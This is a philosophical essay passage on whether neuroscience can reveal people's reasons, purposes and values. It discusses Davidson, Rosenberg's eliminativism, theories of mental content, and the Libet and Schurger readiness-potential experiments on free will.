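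This brings Churchland close to Ricoeur's view that explanation serves understanding. In a review of *What Makes Us Think?*, Gallagher (2001) observes that Ricoeur's willingness to talk at such length with a neuroscientist undermines his claim to keep his distance from neuroscience.

### Davidson on reasons and causes

The strongest challenge to a strict separation came from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In the 1950s many philosophers thought that giving someone's reasons was completely different from giving causes, but Davidson disagreed in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose the engineer has two reasons to resign. She wants to help fight malaria, and she can't stand her manager. Either would make sense of her resignation. But perhaps only her dislike of the manager moved her, and she would have stayed if he had retired. Then she didn't resign *because* she wanted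 to fight malaria, even though that was one of her reasons. Davidson argued that the difference must be that one reason caused her to act and the other did not.

If he is right, neuroscientists can investigate people's reasons. A complete account of the engineer's brain could show which of the two reasons caused her to act, and might correct what she sincerely tells her friends.

Davidson also saw that a wish can cause a person's act without being their reason for it. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be safe, and realises that he could save himself by letting go. This so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. His wish to be safe caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason, or even on purpose.

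Davidson also did not expect brain science to replace talk of reasons. He thought that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect the mental and physical descriptions. To work out what people believe and want, we have to assume that their beliefs and desires are mostly consistent. If the engineer said she wanted children to survive and also hoped the nets would fail, we would suspect we had misheard her. A scientist who gets an odd reading from a neuron does not assume that the neuron is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who could not tell values from mistakes by behaviour alone, lacked this kind of assumption.

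### How to test an interpretation

There is little point in calling an interpretation understanding if nobody could ever show that it was wrong. The sociologist Theodore Abel raised this problem in *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1948), whose title uses the German word for understanding. He describes seeing his neighbour leave his desk on a cold April day, chop some wood and light a fire. Abel understands at once that the neighbour felt chilly. But he argues that he has only applied what he knows from his own experience, which may give him a good hunch but doesn't show that it is correct. The neighbour might have lit the fire to make the room cheerful for a guest.

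Weber had accepted this point decades earlier. A man chopping wood may be earning a wage, gathering fuel or working off anger. Weber held that even the most obvious interpretation is only a hypothesis until someone checks it.

Abel could check his interpretation by asking his neighbour, though people can be wrong about their own reasons, or by continuing to watch him. If the neighbour lights a fire whenever guests are due and never when he is alone in the cold, Abel's interpretation is probably wrong. A complete neuroscience would be a better test, since it could show whether the neighbour would have lit the fire on a warm day.

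Ricoeur thought testing an interpretation was more like arguing a case in court than running an experiment. A text may have several readings, but some account for more of the evidence than others. For example, one could read Pascal's paper as nothing more than the product of a seizure, or as the record of a conversion. A few months before that night, he had told his sister that he was disgusted with worldly life but felt no pull towards God. A few weeks after it, he went on retreat to the abbey of Port-Royal, and he spent much of the rest of his life defending Christianity. These facts suggest that the experience answered a question he already had. Even if he had a seizure, they count against the view that what he experienced during it was meaningless.

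However, a clever interpreter can make almost anything fit, because we use the whole of a life to interpret its details and the details to interpret the whole. It helps to say in advance what would count against an interpretation, and to know when a behavior has no reason behind it. Suppose a man stops asking his wife about her day, and she concludes that he is still angry about a quarrel. If a neurologist then finds frontotemporal dementia, she will see that he stopped because of the illness and not because of a grievance. Ricoeur gave up this kind of evidence when he refused to learn from patients.

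All these tests concern what a person's reasons were, and judging whether those reasons were good takes a different kind of test. Suppose neuroscientists have established that the engineer resigned for the sake of the children. Her sister says this was wrong because a mother should not risk her daughter's security for strangers. The engineer reminds her that their father left a safe job to work as a village doctor, and that she has always admired him for it. The sister now has to find a relevant difference between the two cases, think less of their father or withdraw her criticism. A scan might predict which she would do, but to find out which she should do, the sisters would have to talk about their father, how much money he had saved and what his patients would have done without him.

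## Alex Rosenberg's claim that neuroscience shows there are no purposes

Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher at Duke University, agrees with Raymond Tallis that brain activity can't be about anything. Tallis took this as a reason to deny that the mind is the brain, but Rosenberg is sure that they are the same. He concludes that our thoughts aren't about anything either, so nobody has ever really had a plan or a purpose. Like Harris, he thinks science can settle questions of value and meaning, but he thinks it does so by showing that neither exists.

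In an article about his book *The Atheist's Guide to Reality*, Rosenberg (2011) briefly answers some of life's largest questions. He says that there is no moral difference between right and wrong, and that the reason to be moral is that it makes you feel better than being immoral. He calls love "the solution to a strategic interaction problem" and says that history has no meaning.

### From physics to nihilism

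Rosenberg had already summarised the book in an essay for the National Humanities Center, *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (2009). One of his arguments starts from physics:

> The physical facts fix all the other facts.
> There are no purposes among the physical facts.
> Therefore there are no purposes in living things, human affairs or human thought.

Physicists stopped explaining motion by purposes in the seventeenth century. Living things still seemed to need such explanations until Darwin showed how blind variation and natural selection could produce something as well suited to its job as an eye. Rosenberg thinks Darwin's explanation shows that there are no purposes in nature.

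Rosenberg's conclusion that there are no purposes doesn't follow. The facts about a cat's molecules fix everything about the cat, yet the cat is alive and none of its molecules are. Purposes could similarly exist in brains without existing in particles. The Center for Naturalism's *Is Naturalism Nihilistic?* (2009), an invited reply to Rosenberg's essay, denies that naturalism leads to nihilism and reports that most of the other commentators weren't persuaded either.

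Physics may give us reason to doubt that the universe has a purpose. But the engineer can have the purpose of protecting children from malaria if something in her brain represents their survival and guides what she does. To rule out such purposes, Rosenberg has to show that nothing in a brain represents anything.

Rosenberg argues separately that no morality is correct. He says nearly everyone shares a core morality of cooperation and reciprocity, which natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors to reproduce. It would be a remarkable coincidence if that morality were also correct. Being favoured by selection does not make a morality correct, he argues, because racist and patriarchal norms have had evolutionary advantages too. He also rejects the idea that selection favoured the core morality because it is correct, since selection generally favours convenient beliefs over true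 ones. He calls his position "nice nihilism", because selection has luckily made most of us nice.

This is a debunking argument against all of morality. It shows at most that evolution gives us no reason to trust our moral beliefs, which could still be true or have other support. The example of racist norms also works only on readers who think racism is wrong. Rosenberg can assume that belief for the sake of argument. But if his opponents are entitled to it, they know at least one moral truth that they did not learn from what evolution favoured.

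### Memory in sea slugs and rats

Rosenberg's case that brains represent nothing relies on research that won Nobel Prizes in 2000 and 2014. Neuroscientists knew from Henry Molaison's operation that people need the hippocampus to form new memories of events, but not what happens there. Eric Kandel began with a simpler animal, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches it. After a few shocks to the tail, the slug pulls its gill in harder. Kandel found that certain neurons then released more of a chemical transmitter onto the neurons that move the gill, and grew new connections after repeated shocks. He later found related mechanisms in the hippocampus of mice.

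In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus, now called place cells, fire when the rat is in a particular place, such as one corner of a box. May-Britt and Edvard Moser later found "grid cells" in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many points across the floor, in a regular triangular pattern. Other cells there track the rat's direction and speed. In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg (2022) explains how the place cells combine these signals, and how the rat's brain later replays the same sequences of firing in compressed form when the rat chooses a path. Experimenters can tell from the recordings alone where a rat is, and often where it will go next.

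Rosenberg notices that all these neurons fire in the same way. Whether a cell records a location or a smell depends only on what sets it off and what it sets off. Nothing in the rat reads the firing as a map. As he writes in an essay for Duke Science & Society, *Is Neuroscience a Bigger Threat than Artificial Intelligence?*, "Experimenters decode firing patterns. Rats don't." He argues that human brains have the same kinds of neurons in a similar arrangement, so they must work in the same way.

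On our ordinary view of the mind, if a man goes to the kitchen because he wants coffee and believes there is some there, his desire and his belief must both be about coffee, or they would not lead him there. Rosenberg thinks neuroscientists have found how brains produce behaviour and that nothing in the process is about anything. His point seems to be, as van Woudenberg (2020) puts it in *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science*, that neural circuits are not the sort of thing that could represent the fact that Paris is the capital of France. According to Whereof One Can Speak's *A Guide to Reality, Part 14* (2014), Rosenberg's book contains the sentence "There is no aboutness in reality".

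If Rosenberg is right, Ricoeur's interpretive understanding is mistaken from the start. In an essay for *Time*, which History News Network excerpted as *This philosopher says historians have been going about their job all wrong*, he compares explanations that cite beliefs and desires to Ptolemy's astronomy. He thinks guessing what went through Hitler's mind is no substitute for science, even if it makes a satisfying story.

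### Whether the rat's neurons represent anything

The experiments don't show that the firing is about nothing. An aircraft's autopilot can steer by its altimeter with nobody reading the dial. The altimeter still indicates height, and if it is wrong the aircraft may hit a hill. Similarly, a rat's brain may replay an old route and so send the rat to a corner where there used to be food. It is natural to say that the rat's information was out of date, and hard to say what was wrong with the firing if it wasn't about the corner.

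Rosenberg also emphasizes that brains don't store sentences. Feser (2009), in *Rosenberg responds to his critics*, answers that a state can be directed at an object without expressing a statement about it, much as a finger can point at a tree.

Neuroscientists constantly write that place cells "represent" locations. Rosenberg accepts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of this usage, in which a brain state represents a place if the animal's brain uses a link between the two to do a job such as finding food. The state may reliably occur with that place, or it may belong to a structure that corresponds to the surroundings. Rosenberg replies that this isn't the aboutness that beliefs are supposed to have, and points out that Shea sets aside consciousness, justification, giving reasons to other people and sentence-like structure. But Shea sets these aside because rats' maps lack them and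 many human beliefs have them. His account therefore leaves plenty to explain about human beliefs, but this doesn't show that the maps are about nothing.

### Content from function and surroundings

Ruth Millikan and other philosophers try to explain aboutness by biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping kept hearts in existence, and a heart that stops fails to perform that function. On Millikan's theory, a brain state can fail in the same way. If a rat's place cell helps the rat find food by firing when the rat is at a certain corner, and the cell fires by mistake when the rat is somewhere else, it misrepresents where the rat is.

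These theories don't easily settle exactly what a state represents. Certain cells in a frog's eye respond to small dark moving things, and the frog snaps at them. The cells might represent flies, food or just small dark moving things, and evolution would have favoured them in each case. Rosenberg says that such theories failed but "did come close". His verdict seems too harsh, because even if it is unclear whether the frog's cells represent a fly or food, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing.

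Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on their surroundings. Suppose a distant planet exactly like ours has a copy of the engineer, with every neuron in the same state as hers. The engineer loves her daughter, while her copy loves a different girl, whom the engineer has never met. If one of the girls died, only one of the women would have lost the person she cares about most, but identical brain scans could not show which one.

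If Millikan and Putnam are right, a complete account of the engineer's brain, taken alone, would not reveal even what her values are *about*. A researcher would also have to know what she has encountered and, on Millikan's theory, how her brain came to work as it does. This would also explain why Rosenberg found no content by looking at firing patterns, which don't include those facts.

The gap is small in practice, because the researcher could find out who the engineer's daughter is. Some philosophers also think that the two women share a narrower kind of content, since each wants *her own* daughter to be safe, and a scan might reveal that much. History is harder to do without. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally assembling an exact copy of him. If lightning had made the engineer's copy a minute ago, none of the copy's brain states would have a history, and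 on Millikan's theory she would not yet value anything, even while she packed the girl's lunch. Many philosophers find this hard to believe.

### Whether Rosenberg can state his view

If nothing is about anything, as Rosenberg claims, then his book *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* isn't about reality. He anticipated this objection and answered that the book works by rearranging its readers' neural circuits to remove misinformation, rather than by making statements. But misinformation is information that is wrong about something, so his answer conflicts with his claim.

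Rosenberg answers more fully in his 2022 paper. The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms showed that signals can evolve without thought. Suppose simple organisms release chemicals at random, and those that happen to release a certain chemical near danger and flee when they detect it survive more often. A signalling system will spread, though none of the organisms means anything by it. Rosenberg thinks human language grew from such beginnings, and that the word "true" is a useful tool for coordinating people and need not name any property of sentences. He may be right about how language began, but the example seems to help Millikan at least as much as Rosenberg, because we would call it a false alarm if an organism released the danger chemical when there was no danger.

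He also offers an experiment readers can try. The words "dogs dogs dog dog dogs" sound like nonsense until one learns that "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow. Then they mean that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. Most people feel that the words have acquired a meaning, but Rosenberg suggests that only the reader's mental images have changed. However, someone who has understood the sentence can also say which dogs are following and which would have to stop to make it false, and a new set of images wouldn't be enough for that.

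### Libet, Haynes and the timing of decisions

Rosenberg also appeals to experiments that seem to show that the brain decides before the person does. In *Time of conscious intention to act* (1983), Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked volunteers to make a small hand movement whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot revolve like the hand of a clock. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first wanted to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of electrical activity, the readiness potential, which began about 550 milliseconds before the movement. According to the volunteers' reports, they first wanted to move only about 200 milliseconds before it.

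In 2008 John-Dylan Haynes, Soon, Brass and colleagues asked people in an fMRI scanner to choose freely between a left and a right button. They report in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* that activity in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex predicted which button people would choose up to ten seconds before they were aware of choosing. The signal appeared about seven seconds before that awareness, but blood flow lags behind neural activity by a few seconds. According to the British Psychological Society, up to five seconds before people consciously decided to move, activity in another area predicted when they would do so.

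These predictions were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They may have been based on a slight leaning towards one button. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska later predicted such choices about as well from people's earlier button presses, without a scanner. Haynes's team said in a press release, reprinted by Medical Xpress as *Unconscious decisions in the brain* (2008), that the study did not finally rule out free will, because people might still be able to reverse a decision their brains had prepared. Libet similarly thought that people could consciously veto a movement.

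The philosopher Alfred Mele doubts that Libet timed a decision. According to *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, Mele argues that the volunteers may have reported an urge instead, and that 200 milliseconds is enough time for a conscious intention to follow the urge and start the movement.

### Schurger's reinterpretation

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues questioned whether the readiness potential reflects a decision. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, explain the model that Schurger's team proposed. A signal, x, starts at zero and changes at every moment, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold:

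> Change in x = a steady push + random noise − a leak proportional to x

The push comes from the instruction to move at some point. As x rises, the leak grows until it cancels the push. In the original version, this happens just below the threshold, so the person moves only when random noise raises x to the threshold.

This model can explain the shape of the readiness potential because researchers average many trials, aligned at the moment of movement. If someone found every occasion on which a share price first reached £10 and averaged the weeks before, the average would climb gradually, even if the price moved at random and nobody had decided to push it up. Likewise, the readiness potential could climb for a second or more before the brain has decided anything, with the decision coming only when x reaches the threshold.

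Bogler and colleagues caution that the evidence for random noise is so far indirect, and that a model without noise during the build-up could explain the data about as well. In Schurger's model, the steady push also contributes more than the noise. But Bogler and colleagues are not trying to restore the readiness potential's former role in the debate about free will.

Newer evidence also counts against Libet's reading. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On many trials a tone sounded first, and the students had to stop and say whether they had been preparing to move. If the readiness potential marks an unconscious decision that leads to this preparation, it should have been larger before the tone when they said yes, but it was about the same size when they said no. It was clearly larger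 only when they could not stop themselves in time. Schurger's model fitted these results if the students answered according to whether the signal kept rising after the tone. They might also have relied on other brain activity. Gavenas and colleagues note that researchers using scalp recordings have predicted movements only about 0.6 seconds ahead, with 78% accuracy.

The debate continued in 2026, partly over what the experiments measure. *The performance of mind*, an article from January, points out that Libet's volunteers consciously decided to move when they agreed to follow the instructions, before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact moment came late. *Action fluency and conscious intention*, a study from August, says that researchers still have no agreed definition of voluntary action and that most experiments study only one aspect of it.

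Most of these experiments also study choices that don't matter. In 2019 Uri Maoz, Liad Mudrik and colleagues asked people to choose between two charities. On some trials the choice could determine which charity received $1,000, and on others both would get the same amount whatever people chose. The readiness potential appeared before the pointless choices but seemed absent before the important ones. The engineer has spent a year comparing her charity with her present job, so her decision is much more like the important choices.

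Even on Libet's own interpretation, the results would do little to support Rosenberg's claim that there are no purposes. If a brain unconsciously prepares to press a button, its preparation is directed at an action, so it has a purpose even though the purpose is unconscious.

### Strawson on resentment and love

Apart from these experiments, some people worry that if every decision has a complete cause in the brain, nobody is responsible for anything. P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) contains the best-known reply. Strawson noticed how much we care about other people's attitudes towards us. If a man treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt just as much as if he does it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. Gratitude, forgiveness and love between adults depend on attitudes in a similar way.

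We give up resentment for particular reasons. Perhaps the man who trod on my hand didn't see it, or someone pushed him. Perhaps he is a small child or seriously deluded, in which case we may try to manage or treat him instead of resenting what he did. Determinism doesn't imply that any of these excuses applies to everyone. Even if determinism is true, some people tread on hands out of contempt and others by accident. Strawson also doubted that we could give up such attitudes altogether. If we had the choice, he thought, it would be reasonable to decide by what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism would not settle that.

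Neuroscience can still matter in individual cases. If a scan showed that a man's cruelty came from a brain tumour that had destroyed his self-control, his family might stop resenting him, because they already accepted loss of self-control as an excuse.

Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso doubt that resentment is worth keeping. In a chapter of Caruso and Flanagan's *Neuroexistentialism* (2017), they argue that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame. They think that giving up the belief that people deserve blame would reduce a destructive form of moral anger and might improve our relationships. They say society could still detain dangerous criminals, much as it quarantines people with infectious diseases. Strawson might reply that treating people only as risks to manage would do more harm than good.

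Strawson's argument works less well against Rosenberg than against determinism. If no brain state is about anything, the man who trod on my hand cannot have felt contempt *for me*, and my resentment isn't about him. Strawson assumed that people have attitudes towards one another, so anyone using his argument against Rosenberg must first defend that assumption, perhaps with a theory like Millikan's.

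### Whether neuroscience brings a new threat

In *The Neuroscientific Non-Challenge to Meaning, Morals, and Purpose*, the American legal scholar Stephen Morse argues against the claim that neuroscience shows there are no purposes. He considers two claims that people make about criminals. One is that a criminal is a "victim of neuronal circumstances", because causes in the brain determined the crime, and the other is that a person is "just a pack of neurons". He replies that neither idea is new, and that neither justifies abandoning moral and legal practices that have developed over centuries.

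Morse is surely right about determinism. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, and it makes little difference to the argument whether the causes of a theft are neurons, genes or the movements of atoms. The "pack of neurons" idea would be a greater threat if it meant that people's beliefs and intentions never affect what they do. Neuroscientists would have to show that, and finding the neurons involved in an intention isn't enough. Morse also thinks that nobody can decisively settle the metaphysics of responsibility, so we should ask what sort of world we want to live in. He doesn't want Pereboom and Caruso's world, even if people could bring it about.

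Owen Flanagan and Caruso argue in the opening chapter of their collection that neuroscience has brought a new kind of anxiety, which they call neuroexistentialism. They describe two earlier waves of anxiety. In the first, Kierkegaard, Dostoevsky and Nietzsche faced the possibility that God does not provide a foundation for morality and meaning. In the second, after the Second World War, Sartre, Camus and de Beauvoir could no longer count on human goodness and reason to provide one either. In the third, people learn from science that they are entirely animals and that the mind is the brain.

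Darwin's theory had already implied that humans are animals, but it left some room for a soul. Caruso and Flanagan say that the Roman Catholic Church has accepted evolution since the 1950s on the understanding that God gave souls to the first humans. Neuroscientists make this harder to believe each time they find a brain process that does something people had credited to the soul. This could frighten anyone who thought that life's meaning depended on having a soul.

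Flanagan distinguishes the "hard problem" of how a brain can produce consciousness from what he calls the "really hard problem" of how life can mean anything to short-lived animals in a material world. He and Caruso suggest studying what helps such animals flourish, and they expect neuroscience to contribute. But they do not think the really hard problem is purely scientific, because it concerns what attitude we ought to take to our situation once we know the facts.

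Their view is compatible with Morse's, because neuroscientists might frighten people without giving them any new reason to doubt that their lives have meaning. It is also unclear how many people feel this anxiety. In another chapter, Eddy Nahmias argues that most people can accept that their decisions are brain processes without dread, because they aren't committed to a particular theory of the mind. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jennifer Cole Wright tried to test whether humble people would be less anxious when told that free will is an illusion, but in three of their four studies they couldn't weaken people's belief in free will enough to find out.
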